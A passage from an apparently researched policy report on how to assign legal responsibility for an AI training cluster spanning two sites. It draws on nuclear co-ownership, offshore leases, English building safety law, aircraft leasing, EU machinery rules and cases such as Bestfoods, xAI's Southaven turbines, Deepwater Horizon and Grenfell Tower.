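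A reactor licence can name several companies but allow only one of them to run the reactor. NRC's *In the Matter of Arizona Public Service Company; El Paso Electric Company* (2026) lists seven owners of the Palo Verde plant in Arizona. Arizona Public Service owns 29.1% and is the only one licensed to operate the plant. The other six have "possession-only" rights, which let them own a share. Arizona Public Service makes the technical decisions, except those that need every owner's approval.

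The owners share the costs under a contract, and the NRC normally does not interfere with it. In a 1997 policy statement, however, the NRC reserved the right to hold co-owners jointly and severally liable in "highly unusual situations" after one of them defaults. The staff paper *Denial of Petition on Joint and Several Liability* (Travers, 2000) quotes the statement and names three co-owners that had filed for bankruptcy. Two kept paying their share throughout. The third, Cajun Electric, was still in bankruptcy.

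Suppose Palo Verde needed a $100 million safety repair and El Paso Electric, which owns 15.8%, could not pay. If the other owners covered its part in proportion to their own shares, Arizona Public Service would pay $34.6 million instead of $29.1 million, and the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power would pay $6.8 million instead of $5.7 million. The other owners could still sue El Paso Electric for the difference.

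Six companies, concerned about owners of small shares, asked the NRC to rule this out. They wanted it to turn to the operator first and never charge the others more than their contracts required. The NRC's draft *Denial of Petition for Rulemaking* (2000) explains why it refused. The operator may own little or none of the plant, so it is not always the company with the money. The NRC had also never approved the cost-sharing contracts, but had only checked that the owners could together pay for the plant.

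The NRC conceded that its power was of limited use, because a small owner in financial trouble probably could not pay someone else's share, and a plant without enough money to run safely should be closed. It thought it was more likely to use the power for decommissioning (dismantling a plant and cleaning up the site), which has to be paid for after the plant stops earning income. Closing a training cluster involves no comparable cost, although somebody might have to secure or erase copies of a model left on its machines.

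The petitioners' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Petition for Rulemaking* also argued that the Atomic Energy Act gave the NRC no power to hold non-operating owners jointly and severally liable. The NRC replied that the Act neither expressly authorised nor prohibited this, and relied on its general safety powers and a few earlier orders. NRC (2000), a record of the commissioners' votes, includes a request to delete the reference to one of those orders because the decision had not addressed joint and several liability. A legislature that wanted this power over the parties to a cluster would do better to write it into the statute.

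### Financiers that own part of a reactor

The Marble Hill rule does not make every owner of part of a nuclear plant responsible for it. In 1985 and 1986, Public Service Company of New Mexico, one of Palo Verde's owners, sold parts of its share to investment and banking firms and leased them back. NRC's *In the Matter of Arizona Public Service Company* (2021) explains that the firms owned those parts through trusts, while the New Mexico company kept the control and responsibility under the licence.

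In return, the investors had to stay out of the plant's operation. A condition in the NRC licence barred the lessor from any direct or indirect control over the licensees. The NRC had concluded in 1985 that such deals raised no safety concerns as long as the investors stayed passive and the company leasing the share back still paid its part of the costs.

The financing company at Site A in the running example is in almost the same position. A rule modelled on Palo Verde would leave it off the approval and forbid it to interfere with the machines. This would cause difficulty if a lender or guarantor wanted to take over the lease after a default. The NRC's rules let a creditor hold security over a reactor but not take possession of it without a licence.

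### Consent before a change of control

The July 2026 version of eCFR's *Transfer of licenses* requires the NRC's written consent to any transfer of a reactor licence, whether direct or indirect, voluntary or involuntary. The application must show that the new holder is qualified.

The rule also applies to changes far up the chain of ownership. In January 2026 El Paso Electric asked the NRC for consent because one private individual was replacing another as the holder of about a third of a company that indirectly controls the utility. Nobody proposed any change to the plant, and the public sent no comments. The NRC still reviewed the new holder's qualifications, and it consented 97 days after the application.

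The same rule would interfere with the takeover terms at Lake Mariner, where Google could become the tenant about 45 days after a notice of Fluidstack's default. If the cluster needed a licence of this kind, the lease could pass to Google, but Google could not operate under the licence until the authority agreed. Lenders would presumably want the authority to approve likely successors in advance, as the Data Center Validated End-User programme approved foreign recipients of chips.

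### Offshore oil: one operator, several leaseholders

Oil companies that drill in American federal waters often share a lease. One company may have the drilling staff, while its partners contribute only money. The leaseholders can designate an operator, which runs the work and deals with the regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement.

Under a related rule for offshore minerals other than oil and gas, work on a lease cannot start until the regulator accepts this designation, and the operator can then act for the leaseholders and carry out their obligations, according to eCFR. An engineer on the rig therefore does not have to consult several companies before closing a valve.

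Designating an operator does not release the leaseholders, who remain jointly and severally responsible for their obligations, according to the April 2025 version of CustomsMobile's *Who is responsible for fulfilling leasehold obligations?* If the operator fails to meet an obligation, the regulator may require any or all of the leaseholders to meet it, according to FindLaw's *Who is responsible for fulfilling leasehold obligations*. When a rule requires the leaseholder to do something, the operator and whoever does the work are also responsible for it. This extension of responsibility to contractors became contentious after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout.

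Because all the companies stay liable, the regulator has less need to worry about which operator they choose. Partners that designated a poorly funded operator would mostly be risking their own money. The rule also gives a partner that never visits the rig a reason to ask how the operator is running it.

A company that sells its share remains responsible for obligations that arose before the sale. Casemine's *Who must meet the decommissioning obligations in this subpart?* (2016) says that leaseholders are responsible for decommissioning obligations "as the obligations accrue and until each obligation is met". If a company helped to install a platform in 2010 and sold its share in 2018, and the buyer is now bankrupt, the regulator can make the seller pay to remove the platform. Without such a rule, a large company could avoid the cost by selling an ageing platform to a small one shortly before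 it had to be removed.

This would suit a cluster that changes hands often. If the operator at Site A left halfway through a licence, it would remain responsible for breaches during its own tenure, such as a false statement about the number of chips, but not for its successor's breaches. Chips lose value quickly, so a financing company could have few assets left by the time an authority discovered a breach, and the departed operator might be the only company worth pursuing.

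### High-rise housing in England

Under the Building Safety Act 2022, the lead for an English residential tower is determined by facts about the building, whereas offshore leaseholders can choose their lead. The Act followed the Grenfell Tower fire and a subsequent official review, which found that nobody was clearly responsible for the safety of a building as a whole. Part 4 of the Act, which is in force, covers occupied buildings that contain at least two homes and are at least 18 metres or seven storeys high.

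Several companies may control different parts of such a building. For example, a freeholder might own the structure while a residents' company has to repair the stairs and corridors. The Act makes each an "accountable person", which broadly means anyone who owns a part of the building that residents share or has a legal duty to repair it. Each must assess the risks of fire and structural failure in its own part and take reasonable steps to control them.

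Where a building has several accountable persons, the principal accountable person is normally whoever owns the structure and exterior or has to repair them. They must register the building before anyone moves in and apply for a building assessment certificate when the Building Safety Regulator tells them to. Letting people live in an unregistered building is an offence punishable by up to two years in prison. If it is unclear who holds either role, a tribunal can decide.

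The principal accountable person writes a safety case report for the whole building, which must draw on the other accountable persons' risk assessments. They must all cooperate, so the residents' company could not lawfully withhold its assessment of the corridors. But the principal does not take over the others' duties. If the residents' company let its fire doors deteriorate, the regulator could serve a notice on that company. This differs from the offshore rule, under which the regulator could demand the work from any leaseholder. A managing agent may do the daily work in a tower, but the accountable persons remain responsible for it.

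The role is much easier to transfer than at a nuclear plant. When the freeholder sells the structure, the buyer takes over the role without needing the regulator's prior consent. The seller must hand over the safety information, and the regulator has to be told who is now responsible. If the people in charge fail badly, the regulator can ask the tribunal to appoint a manager to carry out their duties.

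As with English environmental permits, nobody has to certify a part it does not control. But a cluster would need a different way to identify the principal. A tower has one structure that holds up the other parts, and its owner is easy to find. In the cluster, a training job links Sites A and B, so the nearest equivalent to the structure's owner is the developer, which owns no part of either site.

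### Leased aircraft

Airlines lease many of their aircraft from companies that, like the chip owner at Site A, do not operate the equipment they own. Aviation law generally places the duty to fly safely on the operator. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines operational control as "the exercise of authority over initiating, conducting or terminating a flight".

Who has operational control of a leased aircraft depends largely on whether the lease includes crew. In a dry lease, the owner supplies an aircraft without a crew, and the airline that leases it normally has operational control. In a wet lease, the owner also supplies at least one crew member and usually keeps control. For wet leases between airlines, the FAA reads the agreement, determines who has control, and amends the airlines' operating permissions to match.

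A company that rents bare servers and runs them with its own engineers resembles an airline with a dry lease. A company that sends jobs to machines run by a cloud company is closer to an airline with a wet lease. Under this approach, the cluster operator would be responsible at Site A, but the developer would be responsible at a site where it leased the chips and ran them with its own staff.

The approach also protects investors. A federal statute generally shields aircraft owners, long-term lessors and lenders from liability for injuries and damage unless they possessed the aircraft or had operational control of it. If they could lose far more than the aircraft's value after a crash, they would charge more for leases or demand a say in how the airline operated the aircraft, and neither would obviously improve safety.

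Companies can try to misuse a control test. An operator without the licence needed to carry paying passengers might describe a charter as a dry lease, so that the customer appears to be in charge of the flight. The customer may not know that it has taken on the duties of a pilot's employer. The FAA therefore requires many leases of large aircraft to include a written clause naming the party in control and that party's signed statement that it understands its responsibilities. The FAA must also receive a copy. The parties' description of the arrangement does not bind the FAA if someone else was actually in control.

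Leasing also divides duties between countries. The Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation, makes the country where an aircraft is registered responsible for matters such as its airworthiness certificate and the crew's licences. That works poorly if an aircraft registered in Ireland spends ten years flying for an airline in Brazil. Article 83 *bis*, in force since 1997, lets the country of registration transfer some or all of these duties to the operator's country. The country of registration is then no longer responsible for the duties it has transferred. Other countries that have accepted the article must recognise the transfer once the two governments have registered and published their agreement, or have notified them directly.

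Article 83 *bis* lets governments transfer duties to each other and does not change which company must comply. A similar rule would matter for a cluster that crossed a border. If Site A were in Norway and Site B in Sweden, the two governments could agree that Norway would examine the training run as a whole while each continued to inspect its own site. Without an agreement, both might examine the run, or each might leave it to the other.

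The definition of operational control is harder to apply to training than to flying. The developer initiates a run and conducts it through software, but each operator can terminate the part at its own site. A pilot can refuse an unsafe flight because most of the danger is visible from the cockpit, but a cluster operator cannot see what a model is for.

### Machines joined into one production line

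European machinery law comes closest to addressing two sites that become a cluster only when somebody connects them. The Machinery Directive of 2006 still applies in December 2026, and a regulation adopted in 2023 is due to replace it on 20 January 2027. Both treat a group of machines as a single machine if they are arranged and controlled to work as "an integral whole" towards the same end.

Suppose a drinks company buys a filling machine, a conveyor and a capping machine from three suppliers, each of which has certified its own machine. If the drinks company connects them under one control system, it becomes the manufacturer of the line. It has to assess the dangers that arise where the machines meet, such as a conveyor that keeps pushing bottles into a stopped capping machine. It then signs a declaration that the line complies with EU rules and attaches the CE mark to show this. If an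 engineering firm designs and supplies the complete line, the firm is normally the manufacturer.

The integrator certifies the whole line because a supplier cannot foresee every line its machine might join. For most machinery, the integrator does this without asking an authority first, though inspectors can later demand its technical file. The three suppliers remain responsible for their own machines, and the drinks company, as an employer, is responsible for its workers' safety. Buying the line does not make a company its manufacturer, but under the new regulation, a company that makes a substantial modification, physical or digital, takes on the manufacturer's duties for the part it affects.

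The European Commission's guide to the directive gives three criteria for an assembly. The machines must have a common function and a common control system, and each must directly affect the operation of the others or of the whole line. Sites A and B would probably meet all three during a joint run, because the developer's software controls both and each site's updates change the model at the other. Neither these criteria nor the American export rule relies on a bandwidth figure.

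The directive also requires stop controls to halt related equipment if its continued operation could be dangerous. An equivalent rule for clusters would require the developer to show, before training starts, that a stop order would reach both sites. Methods like Decoupled DiLoCo keep one site training when the other drops out, so a developer using one would have to build in a shared stop command or arrange one with both operators.

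### Four patterns applied to the two sites

In nuclear licensing, all the owners hold the licence. In offshore oil and English housing, one party leads and the others stay liable, though for different amounts. In aviation, the duty falls on whoever has control, and under machinery law the integrator must certify the whole assembly. The table adapts each pattern to Sites A and B, assuming that one developer is training one model across both.

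| Pattern | Who would apply | Who would answer for poor security at Site B | If another developer took over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All hold the licence | Both operators and the developer | The second operator first; the others as a last resort | Needs consent beforehand |
| One leads, all stay liable | The developer, as lead applicant | Offshore version: any of them. English version: the second operator | Notice of a new lead; the old one still answers for past breaches |
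| Duty follows control | Each operator for its site, the developer for the run | The second operator | The duty for the run moves automatically |
| Integrator certifies | The developer, using the operators' declarations | The second operator for its own site; the developer if the fault lay in how it joined the sites | Needs a new certificate if the new run joins the sites differently |

Copying the nuclear rule exactly would leave out the developer. Marble Hill put owners on the licence, and the developer owns neither chips nor buildings. Its closest counterpart at Palo Verde would be an electricity customer, which needs no reactor licence. An authority would have to add the developer because the developer controls the training job. The authority would also have to decide whether to include the site owner at Site A, which owns a building essential to the cluster but none of the computing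 equipment.

With one party in the lead, the authority would receive a single application for all 120,000 chips. The choice between the offshore and English versions matters most if something goes wrong. Suppose the second operator let an intruder copy the model. Under the offshore version, the authority could fine the operator at Site A, which had no access to the building where the copying happened. That operator would probably raise its price to cover the risk, or refuse to take part in joint runs with companies it did not know. Under the English version, the operator at Site A would not be fined, but the authority would be unable to collect anything if the second operator was insolvent.

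A control test adjusts fastest, because the duty passes to another company whenever control does. But it would cover the whole cluster only if the law treated the joint training run as something a company can control separately from the machines.

The integrator rule would apply as soon as the two sites together pass the hypothetical 100,000-chip threshold. The developer could not escape the rule by arguing that each site is below the threshold, just as the drinks company could not rely on three separate certificates. But the integrator might be hard to identify in practice. A cloud company that offers linked sites as a standard product, as Microsoft can with its own data centres, has joined them before any developer arrives. The cloud company would then be the natural integrator, and the developer would be using a cluster that someone else had certified.

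### Where the comparison with older industries fails

El Paso Electric waited 97 days for consent, which is only an inconvenience for owners who expect to hold a reactor for decades. The training run in the running example lasts 90 days, so if a new developer had to wait 97 days for consent, the answer would arrive a week after the run could have finished. A cloud company can also reassign chips within minutes, much faster than a reactor can change users. Prior consent might work for a new operator or a new link between sites, but for each new job the authority would have to rely on notice or on limits agreed in advance.

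A training cluster's size is also much easier to change than a tower's, because a developer can join two sites for a single run. The authority would therefore need records of the run as well as inspections of the buildings.

Suspending an aircraft's approval protects people because the aircraft must stay on the ground. Suspending a cluster's approval protects them much less once a developer has finished training, since the developer can copy the model to machines anywhere. The older regimes can concentrate on whoever has the equipment because most of the danger stays with it. The same approach to a cluster covers theft and physical security, but not what the developer later does with the model.

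Safety certificates also depend on an agreed standard of what is safe. An engineer can test whether a guard keeps hands out of a machine or a fire door withstands fire for an hour. No comparable standard exists for deciding in advance that a training run will produce a safe model. For now, an integrator's certificate for Sites A and B could credibly cover the number of chips, the security of the buildings and the ability to stop the run, but not the safety of the model.

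## What happened when responsibility was disputed

Licensing rules are meant to settle who is responsible before anything goes wrong, but courts and inquiries often have to decide afterwards, when each company has a reason to blame another. Four disputes resemble ones that could arise at a shared cluster. In *Bestfoods*, the government pursued a parent company over its subsidiary's chemical plant. At xAI's data centres near Memphis, subsidiaries hold the sites and deal with the permits. The Deepwater Horizon litigation involved an investor that owned part of an oil well but did not run it. At Grenfell Tower, several firms each controlled part of a building project.

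### A parent company at its subsidiary's plant

The 1998 U.S. Supreme Court case *U.S. v. Bestfoods* concerned a polluted chemical plant near Muskegon, Michigan. A company known as Ott II owned the plant from 1965 to 1972. CPC International, later renamed Bestfoods, owned all of Ott II. Ott II no longer existed by the time the government sued over the cost of the clean-up, so it pursued CPC.

The Superfund statute of 1980 makes both the owner and the operator of a polluting site liable. The trial court held CPC liable mainly because it owned Ott II and controlled its board. The appeal court thought a parent was normally liable only if a court could disregard the subsidiary's separate legal status, which usually requires some abuse, such as fraud.

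The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed with both. A parent is generally not liable for what its subsidiary does, which Justice Souter called a "bedrock principle", according to Waste360's *Are Parents Liable for Subsidiary Sin?*. But a parent that operates the plant itself is liable for its own actions. To count as an operator, it must "manage, direct, or conduct operations specifically related to pollution", according to the decision as quoted in Mondaq's *Environmental Law Bulletin*. This includes making decisions about complying with environmental rules, but controlling the subsidiary's budget or board is not enough.

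Many companies share executives with their subsidiaries, and the Court presumed that such people act for the subsidiary when they do its business. The Court was more interested in CPC's environmental affairs director, who held no post at Ott II but had taken a prominent part in dealing with the plant's pollution. It did not decide whether his work made CPC an operator, and sent the case back for the lower court to examine CPC's relationship with the plant itself.

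If the cluster operator at Site A were a subsidiary of the developer, a rule like this would not make the developer responsible for security there merely because it owned the operator. The developer probably would be responsible if its own head of security decided who could enter the server halls. This discourages developers from directing a subsidiary's security and then denying responsibility for it. But it also gives a cautious developer a reason to keep its best security staff away from the subsidiary's site.

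### The gas turbines at xAI's data centres

xAI, which SpaceX now owns, develops the Grok models. At Colossus 1, its first data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, it ran up to 35 gas turbines that critics said lacked permits. It later removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. The county issued the construction permit in July 2025 to a company called CTC Property, as Pallone (2026), a letter from a member of Congress to Elon Musk, records. Another company, Solaris, seems to have supplied the turbines (512 Pixels' *xAI May Turn to North Mississippi for Powering Second Memphis Site*). The permit holder, the developer and the probable supplier were therefore three different companies.

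For Colossus 2, xAI put the power plant about a mile from the data centre, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Its subsidiary MZX Tech bought the land in July 2025. According to the *Complaint* (2026) filed by the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, the companies installed 27 turbines there between August and December without an air permit. The NAACP estimated that these could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the usual threshold for a major source. By October 2026 the NAACP's lawsuit concerned 69 turbines.

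It is unclear who owned the first 27 turbines. The complaint alleges that MZX owned the plant. Solaris Energy Infrastructure's *Form 10-Q* (2026) describes a joint venture, owned 50.1% by Solaris and 49.9% by MZX, that would rent power equipment to MZX. But none of those leases had begun by 31 March 2026, and turbines had already been running at Southaven for months by then, so those turbines were probably covered by some other arrangement. The NAACP did not sue Solaris.

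The companies mainly argued that they did not need a permit because the turbines sat on trailers and were "mobile" and "temporary". The NAACP replied that the turbines did not move while operating. They stood on concrete pads with gas lines, electrical lines and transformers, and some had exhaust stacks about three storeys high. Public authorities also disagreed on this point.

| Authority | Position on the turbines |
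| --- | --- |
| Shelby County, Tennessee | Said those at Colossus 1 needed no permit, then issued one for 15 of them |
| Mississippi's environment department | Allowed up to 12 months without a permit at Southaven, then gave some turbines another five months |
| EPA | Restated in January 2026 that such turbines need permits |
| US Justice Department | Asked the court in June 2026 to dismiss the lawsuit, citing national security |
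| Federal district court | Ruled in October 2026 that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's rules |

Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports the positions of the county and EPA, and Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) reports Mississippi's extension.

The complaint treats MZX as the plant's owner and an operator, and xAI as a second operator. Its allegation that xAI took part in "managing, directing, or conducting operations and decision-making related to pollution" closely follows *Bestfoods*. The main evidence is that xAI's vice-president of operations wrote to the state in July 2025 about "our plans to build energy resources at our property". The state addressed its reply to him at xAI. He was also authorised to sign regulatory documents for MZX.

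That second role could help xAI, since a court applying *Bestfoods* might presume that he was acting for MZX. But his emails could rebut that presumption, because he wrote them as a representative of xAI. There would have been much less to dispute if a permit application had required him to state which company he was acting for and which company made the decisions about pollution.

But the court has not yet had to resolve this. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026) lists xAI's three arguments for dismissal, which were that the turbines were mobile, that the NAACP had no standing to sue, and that private lawsuits under the Clean Air Act were unconstitutional. None concerned which company ran the plant. Judge Debra Brown rejected all three on 30 October. Earlier that month she had let the federal government join the case but refused to let it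 end the lawsuit.

As of early December 2026, no court has decided whether xAI or MZX broke the law. On 30 November, the federal government asked for permission to appeal against the court's refusal to dismiss the case, according to *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* (Setty, 2026). The NAACP has asked for an order to stop the turbines while the case continues, and there is no sign of a ruling on that request.

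Meanwhile, the turbines have continued to power Colossus 2. Mississippi issued a permit in March for a permanent plant at Southaven (Wittenberg 2026, *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*). MZX had submitted the plant's pollution modelling. xAI says it has agreed with the state to remove all 69 temporary turbines by July 2027, almost two years after the first ones arrived.

The possible fine is unlikely to have much effect on a company of this size. According to the complaint, the maximum is $124,426 for each day of violation, or about $45 million for one violation lasting a year. At full delivery, Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for capacity at the two Colossus sites, so $45 million is less than half a day's rent. The fine could be several times higher if the court counted several violations a day, but an order to stop the turbines would still matter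 far more because it could interrupt the data centre's income.

Anthropic is not a defendant, and it agreed to rent this capacity only after the NAACP had sued. It may benefit from the turbines' electricity, but the Clean Air Act regulates the owners and operators of a pollution source, not every customer of the data centre.

### Deepwater Horizon's passive co-owner

On 20 April 2010, a blowout at the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers. BP ran the well and owned 65% of it. Anadarko Petroleum owned 25%, and MOEX, a company in the Mitsui group, owned 10%. Transocean owned the drilling rig, the Deepwater Horizon. The trial judge, Carl Barbier, found that 3.19 million barrels of oil had spilled.

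Under the Clean Water Act, the government can seek a civil penalty from the owner, operator or person in charge of an offshore facility that leaks oil, without having to prove fault. In 2012 Judge Barbier ruled that BP and Anadarko were automatically liable as co-owners of the well, according to Energy Voice. The companies argued that the oil had escaped from Transocean's equipment. An appeal court rejected this in 2014 because control of the oil had first been lost in the well, and the Supreme Court let that decision stand.

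Anadarko had "no say" in operations, according to AP's *Gulf Oil Spill*. Barbier agreed that it was not at fault but held that its 25% stake made it part of the "polluting enterprise" responsible for the disaster (Stempel (2015), in *Anadarko Ordered To Pay $159.5 Million Fine for 2010 Gulf Spill*). Anadarko's lack of control therefore reduced its penalty but did not prevent one.

The maximum for a company that had not been grossly negligent was $1,100 a barrel:

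3.19 million barrels × $1,100 ≈ $3.51 billion

The government asked for more than $1 billion. On 30 November 2015, Barbier set the penalty at $159.5 million, a figure that EPA confirms in its list of rulings on the spill. This was $50 a barrel, or 4.5% of the maximum.

The Act lists eight factors for a judge to consider. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Passive Owner Fined Nearly $160MM for DWH Spill* (2015), Barbier treated most of them as neutral. The seriousness of the spill favoured a large penalty, and Anadarko's lack of culpability favoured a smaller one. Courthouse News reported that Anadarko had violated the Act at least ten times before, but that Barbier considered most of those violations minor.

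BP's position was much worse. Barbier found in 2014 that it had been grossly negligent, which raised its maximum civil penalty to about $4,300 a barrel, or $13.7 billion (Bronstad (2015), in *US judge rules that BP should face maximum civil penalty*). BP settled for $14.9 billion before he set an amount. The civil penalty under the Clean Water Act made up $5.5 billion of that, and most of the rest paid for damage to natural resources.

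| Company | Role at the well | Federal Clean Water Act penalty | Per barrel spilled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BP | Operator and 65% owner | $5.5 billion, by settlement | $1,724 |
| Transocean | Owner of the rig | $1 billion, by settlement | $313 |
| Anadarko | 25% owner | $159.5 million, by court order | $50 |
| MOEX | 10% owner | $45 million, by settlement | $14 |

Three of these amounts were negotiated, so they also reflect what each side thought it might win or lose in court. But the differences are too large for ownership alone to explain. BP's share of the well was 2.6 times Anadarko's, but its penalty was 34 times as large.

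Each company paid its own penalty, and the judge did not make Anadarko pay any of BP's, so this was not joint and several liability. Anadarko's penalty was also much smaller than the $4 billion it had paid BP in 2011 to settle its share of the costs of the spill, which did not cover fines. MOEX paid BP more than $1 billion, according to gCaptain's *Anadarko Ordered to Pay $159.5 Million for Deepwater Horizon Spill*. A non-operating partner may therefore owe much more under its contract with the operator than in penalties to the regulator.

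At Site A, the financing company resembles Anadarko because it owns the chips directly but does not run them. If a cluster law followed the Clean Water Act and the operator's negligence let somebody steal a model, the authority could fine the financing company without proving that the company was at fault. The fine would probably be small, but lenders would still want to know about the risk before financing the chips.

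### Grenfell Tower's refurbishment

A fire on 14 June 2017 at Grenfell Tower, a block of social housing in London, killed 72 people. It spread rapidly through combustible cladding that contractors had added to the tower during a recent refurbishment.

The landlord, the Kensington and Chelsea Tenant Management Organisation (TMO), was the client for the refurbishment. Studio E was the architect, Rydon the main contractor and Harley the cladding subcontractor. Exova advised on fire safety. The Building Regulations required the outside walls to resist the spread of fire adequately, and the local council's building control department had to check that the work complied.

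Exova drafted a fire safety strategy for the refurbished Grenfell Tower but never completed it, and none of the people who drafted it visited the building (Inside Housing's *What the Grenfell Tower Inquiry report said about the key players*). Rydon became the main contractor in 2014 and did not appoint Exova to its design team. Exova's lawyer told the public inquiry that the firm had been "frozen out" of the project, according to ITV's *Grenfell Tower final report* (2024). Studio E did not make sure Exova finished the strategy (Dezeen's *Grenfell Tower*).

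The inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found that Studio E, Rydon and Harley had not properly understood their contractual duties or had paid little attention to them. Each "assumed that someone else was responsible" for matters affecting fire safety, according to Construction Management's *The companies blamed for the Grenfell disaster*. The report also found that everyone involved in choosing the cladding materials thought someone else was responsible for making sure they were safe.

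Exova's involvement may have made this worse. The inquiry concluded that its presence gave the TMO and the designers "a false sense of security" and led some of them to believe that somebody had dealt with fire safety properly (Building). In this respect, a specialist's unfinished report was more dangerous than no report, because without one the others might have realised they still needed advice.

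Something similar could happen at Sites A and B. Suppose a security firm drafts a plan for Site A before the fibre link exists. The second operator then joins the project, and nobody asks the firm to cover Site B or the link. The developer knows a specialist has worked on the project, and each operator assumes the developer has checked the whole cluster. Every company's contract could mention security without any of them having examined what happens when an intruder moves from one site to the other.

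The firms went on blaming one another after the fire. As the inquiry's second phase began in 2020, its chief lawyer said every firm closely involved had tried to shift the blame, and only the council's building control department had accepted its failure (Morby (2020), in *Grenfell Tower firms accused of merry-go-round of buck passing*). Firms facing lawsuits had obvious reasons to blame others, so their statements are weak evidence of what they believed during the refurbishment. The 2024 finding is stronger evidence because the inquiry had by then questioned the people involved and examined the project's documents.

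The inquiry divided responsibility among several parties. It gave Studio E "a very significant degree of responsibility", and said that Rydon and Exova each bore "considerable responsibility". It also criticised the government, the manufacturers, the TMO and the council. A public inquiry in the UK cannot decide civil or criminal liability, so these findings did not determine what any firm had to pay. Studio E had gone into liquidation in 2020, according to Building Design's *Grenfell Inquiry report*, so little of the firm remained to be held responsible. By the time the inquiry reported, the Building Safety Act had changed the rules for occupied towers.

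### Does liability without control change conduct?

These four cases show how shared responsibility can break down, but they cannot show how often it does. Two are disasters, and the other two are lawsuits that attracted unusual attention. Partners that share a well for 30 years without an accident produce no judgment or inquiry report. Estimating how often shared responsibility fails would require knowing how many projects divided it, and how often comparable projects with a single responsible company failed.

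In *Bestfoods* and the Anadarko ruling, liability without control depended on whether a company owned the facility itself or shares in the company that owned it. Anadarko had to pay because it owned part of the Macondo well itself, though only a quarter. CPC owned all the shares in Ott II, which owned the plant, but that ownership did not make CPC liable.

The distinction makes sense in company law, but investors in a cluster could easily exploit it. A financing company that owned the chips would be in Anadarko's position, and its investors would be in CPC's. If the financing company could not pay a penalty, the authority could not normally collect from the investors. Making chip owners liable might therefore lead investors to put each batch of chips in a separate company, as they often do already for other reasons.

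The Anadarko case gives limited support to the idea that liability makes passive owners more careful. Suppose an owner thought the chance of a comparable disaster was 1 in 1,000 each year (an invented figure). The expected cost of a $159.5 million penalty would be about $160,000 a year, which might justify paying one engineer to monitor the operator. Including the $4 billion that Anadarko paid BP would raise the expected cost to about $4.2 million a year, which would justify much more supervision.

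Anadarko and MOEX already faced both kinds of cost before the blowout, but that did not prevent it. Their case shows that a partner can have billions of dollars at stake and still leave the important decisions to the operator. Liability may still have led owners of other wells to choose better operators or insist on safer equipment.

The two American rulings also give companies a reason to stay passive. Anadarko paid a low penalty partly because it played no role in the events that led to the blowout. Under *Bestfoods*, a parent company is safest if it leaves the handling of pollution to its subsidiary. If the chip owner at Site A sent an engineer to inspect the operator's security and the engineer missed a fault, the owner might be worse off than if it had sent no one. A law meant to encourage owners to check on operators would have to avoid penalising them for doing so.

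The Grenfell Tower fire shows that parties with control may also fail to take care. The architect, the contractors and the fire engineer could each have prevented or questioned the choice of cladding. Extra liability for passive parties might have made the tenant management organisation ask more questions, but the more basic problem was that firms with the power to act thought the duty belonged to someone else. Assigning each duty to whoever controls the matter would not have solved this unless the firms had also agreed, before work began, who controlled what.

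At Southaven the companies had less reason to be confused about their roles, because one official represented both. Naming a responsible party more clearly would probably not have prevented the dispute, since the companies and the state thought no permit was necessary. The same problem could arise with a training cluster if a developer considered two linked sites too loosely connected to need an approval. The developer could be willing to accept responsibility for any approval the law required and still start the training run without one.

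In most of these cases, what individuals did mattered more than the companies' titles. The Supreme Court was interested in what CPC's environmental director did at the plant, and the NAACP relies on emails from xAI's vice-president. The Grenfell inquiry traced an unfinished draft from one firm to the next. At a cluster, comparable records would show who approved the connection between the sites, who could log in to the machines and who could order the run to stop. Several companies would each hold part of those records, and some companies might delete their part when a lease ended.

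A company may also close before it can be held responsible. Ott II no longer existed when the government sued over its plant, and Studio E went into liquidation three years after the fire. A financing company set up to own one batch of chips could likewise cease to exist before an authority discovered a breach.

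## Arguments and proposals for choosing the responsible party

Legislators must choose a responsible party before anything has gone wrong, without the emails and witness statements that a court can use. Much of the theory behind that choice was developed between 1970 and 1986 in work on road accidents, teams of employees and corporate fraud.

### The economics of assigning a duty

Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them, and should therefore place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. In 1972 he and Jon Hirschoff proposed a more practical version of this test, which places the cost on the party best able to compare the harm with the cost of preventing it and to act on that comparison.

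Under this test, the responsible party at Sites A and B depends on the harm. If an intruder could walk into a server hall at Site B, the second operator can fix the lock most cheaply. If the model itself is likely to be dangerous, only the developer can decide not to train it. The theory therefore supports choosing a responsible party for each risk more readily than choosing one for the whole cluster.

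Calabresi also suggested that when nobody knows who can avoid the harm most cheaply, its cost should fall on the party that can most easily pay others to take precautions. In the running example, that party is the developer, because it deals with both operators, while the operators may have no contract with each other.

Suppose a safeguard costs $4 million a year and cuts expected harm by $10 million. If the developer, the two operators and the financing company share any loss equally, each would save only $2.5 million by buying the safeguard, so none will buy it. A company that bore the whole loss would save $10 million and would buy it. A company gains from buying only if it bears more than 40% of the loss, and at most two companies can bear that much.

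Bengt Holmström showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that this problem is general. When people produce something together and nobody outside can tell how hard each one worked, no way of dividing exactly what they produced gives all of them a reason to work as hard as would be best for the group. One solution is to make every member bear the full loss. Each of the four companies would then save $10 million by acting, but together they would be charged $40 million for $10 million of harm. Investors would demand much higher returns for joining such a project, if they joined at all.

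Holmström assumed that nobody could see who had shirked. An authority that knows which company should have bought the safeguard can simply charge that company. An approval can help by recording in advance which company is supposed to buy it.

The companies can also solve the problem by contract. If each paid $1 million towards the safeguard, each would be $1.5 million better off. Not all of them have to agree, since any two would save $5 million between them. But each would rather be one of the two that get the protection free. They also have to know that the safeguard exists and be able to check that somebody installed it, which is difficult for a financing company without engineers.

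Contracts can also undo the effect of a legal duty. If the law makes the second operator bear the whole loss but the developer has promised to reimburse it, the operator saves nothing by spending $4 million on security. The developer then has a reason to improve security at Site B, but it can do so only if its contract gives it a say over security there.

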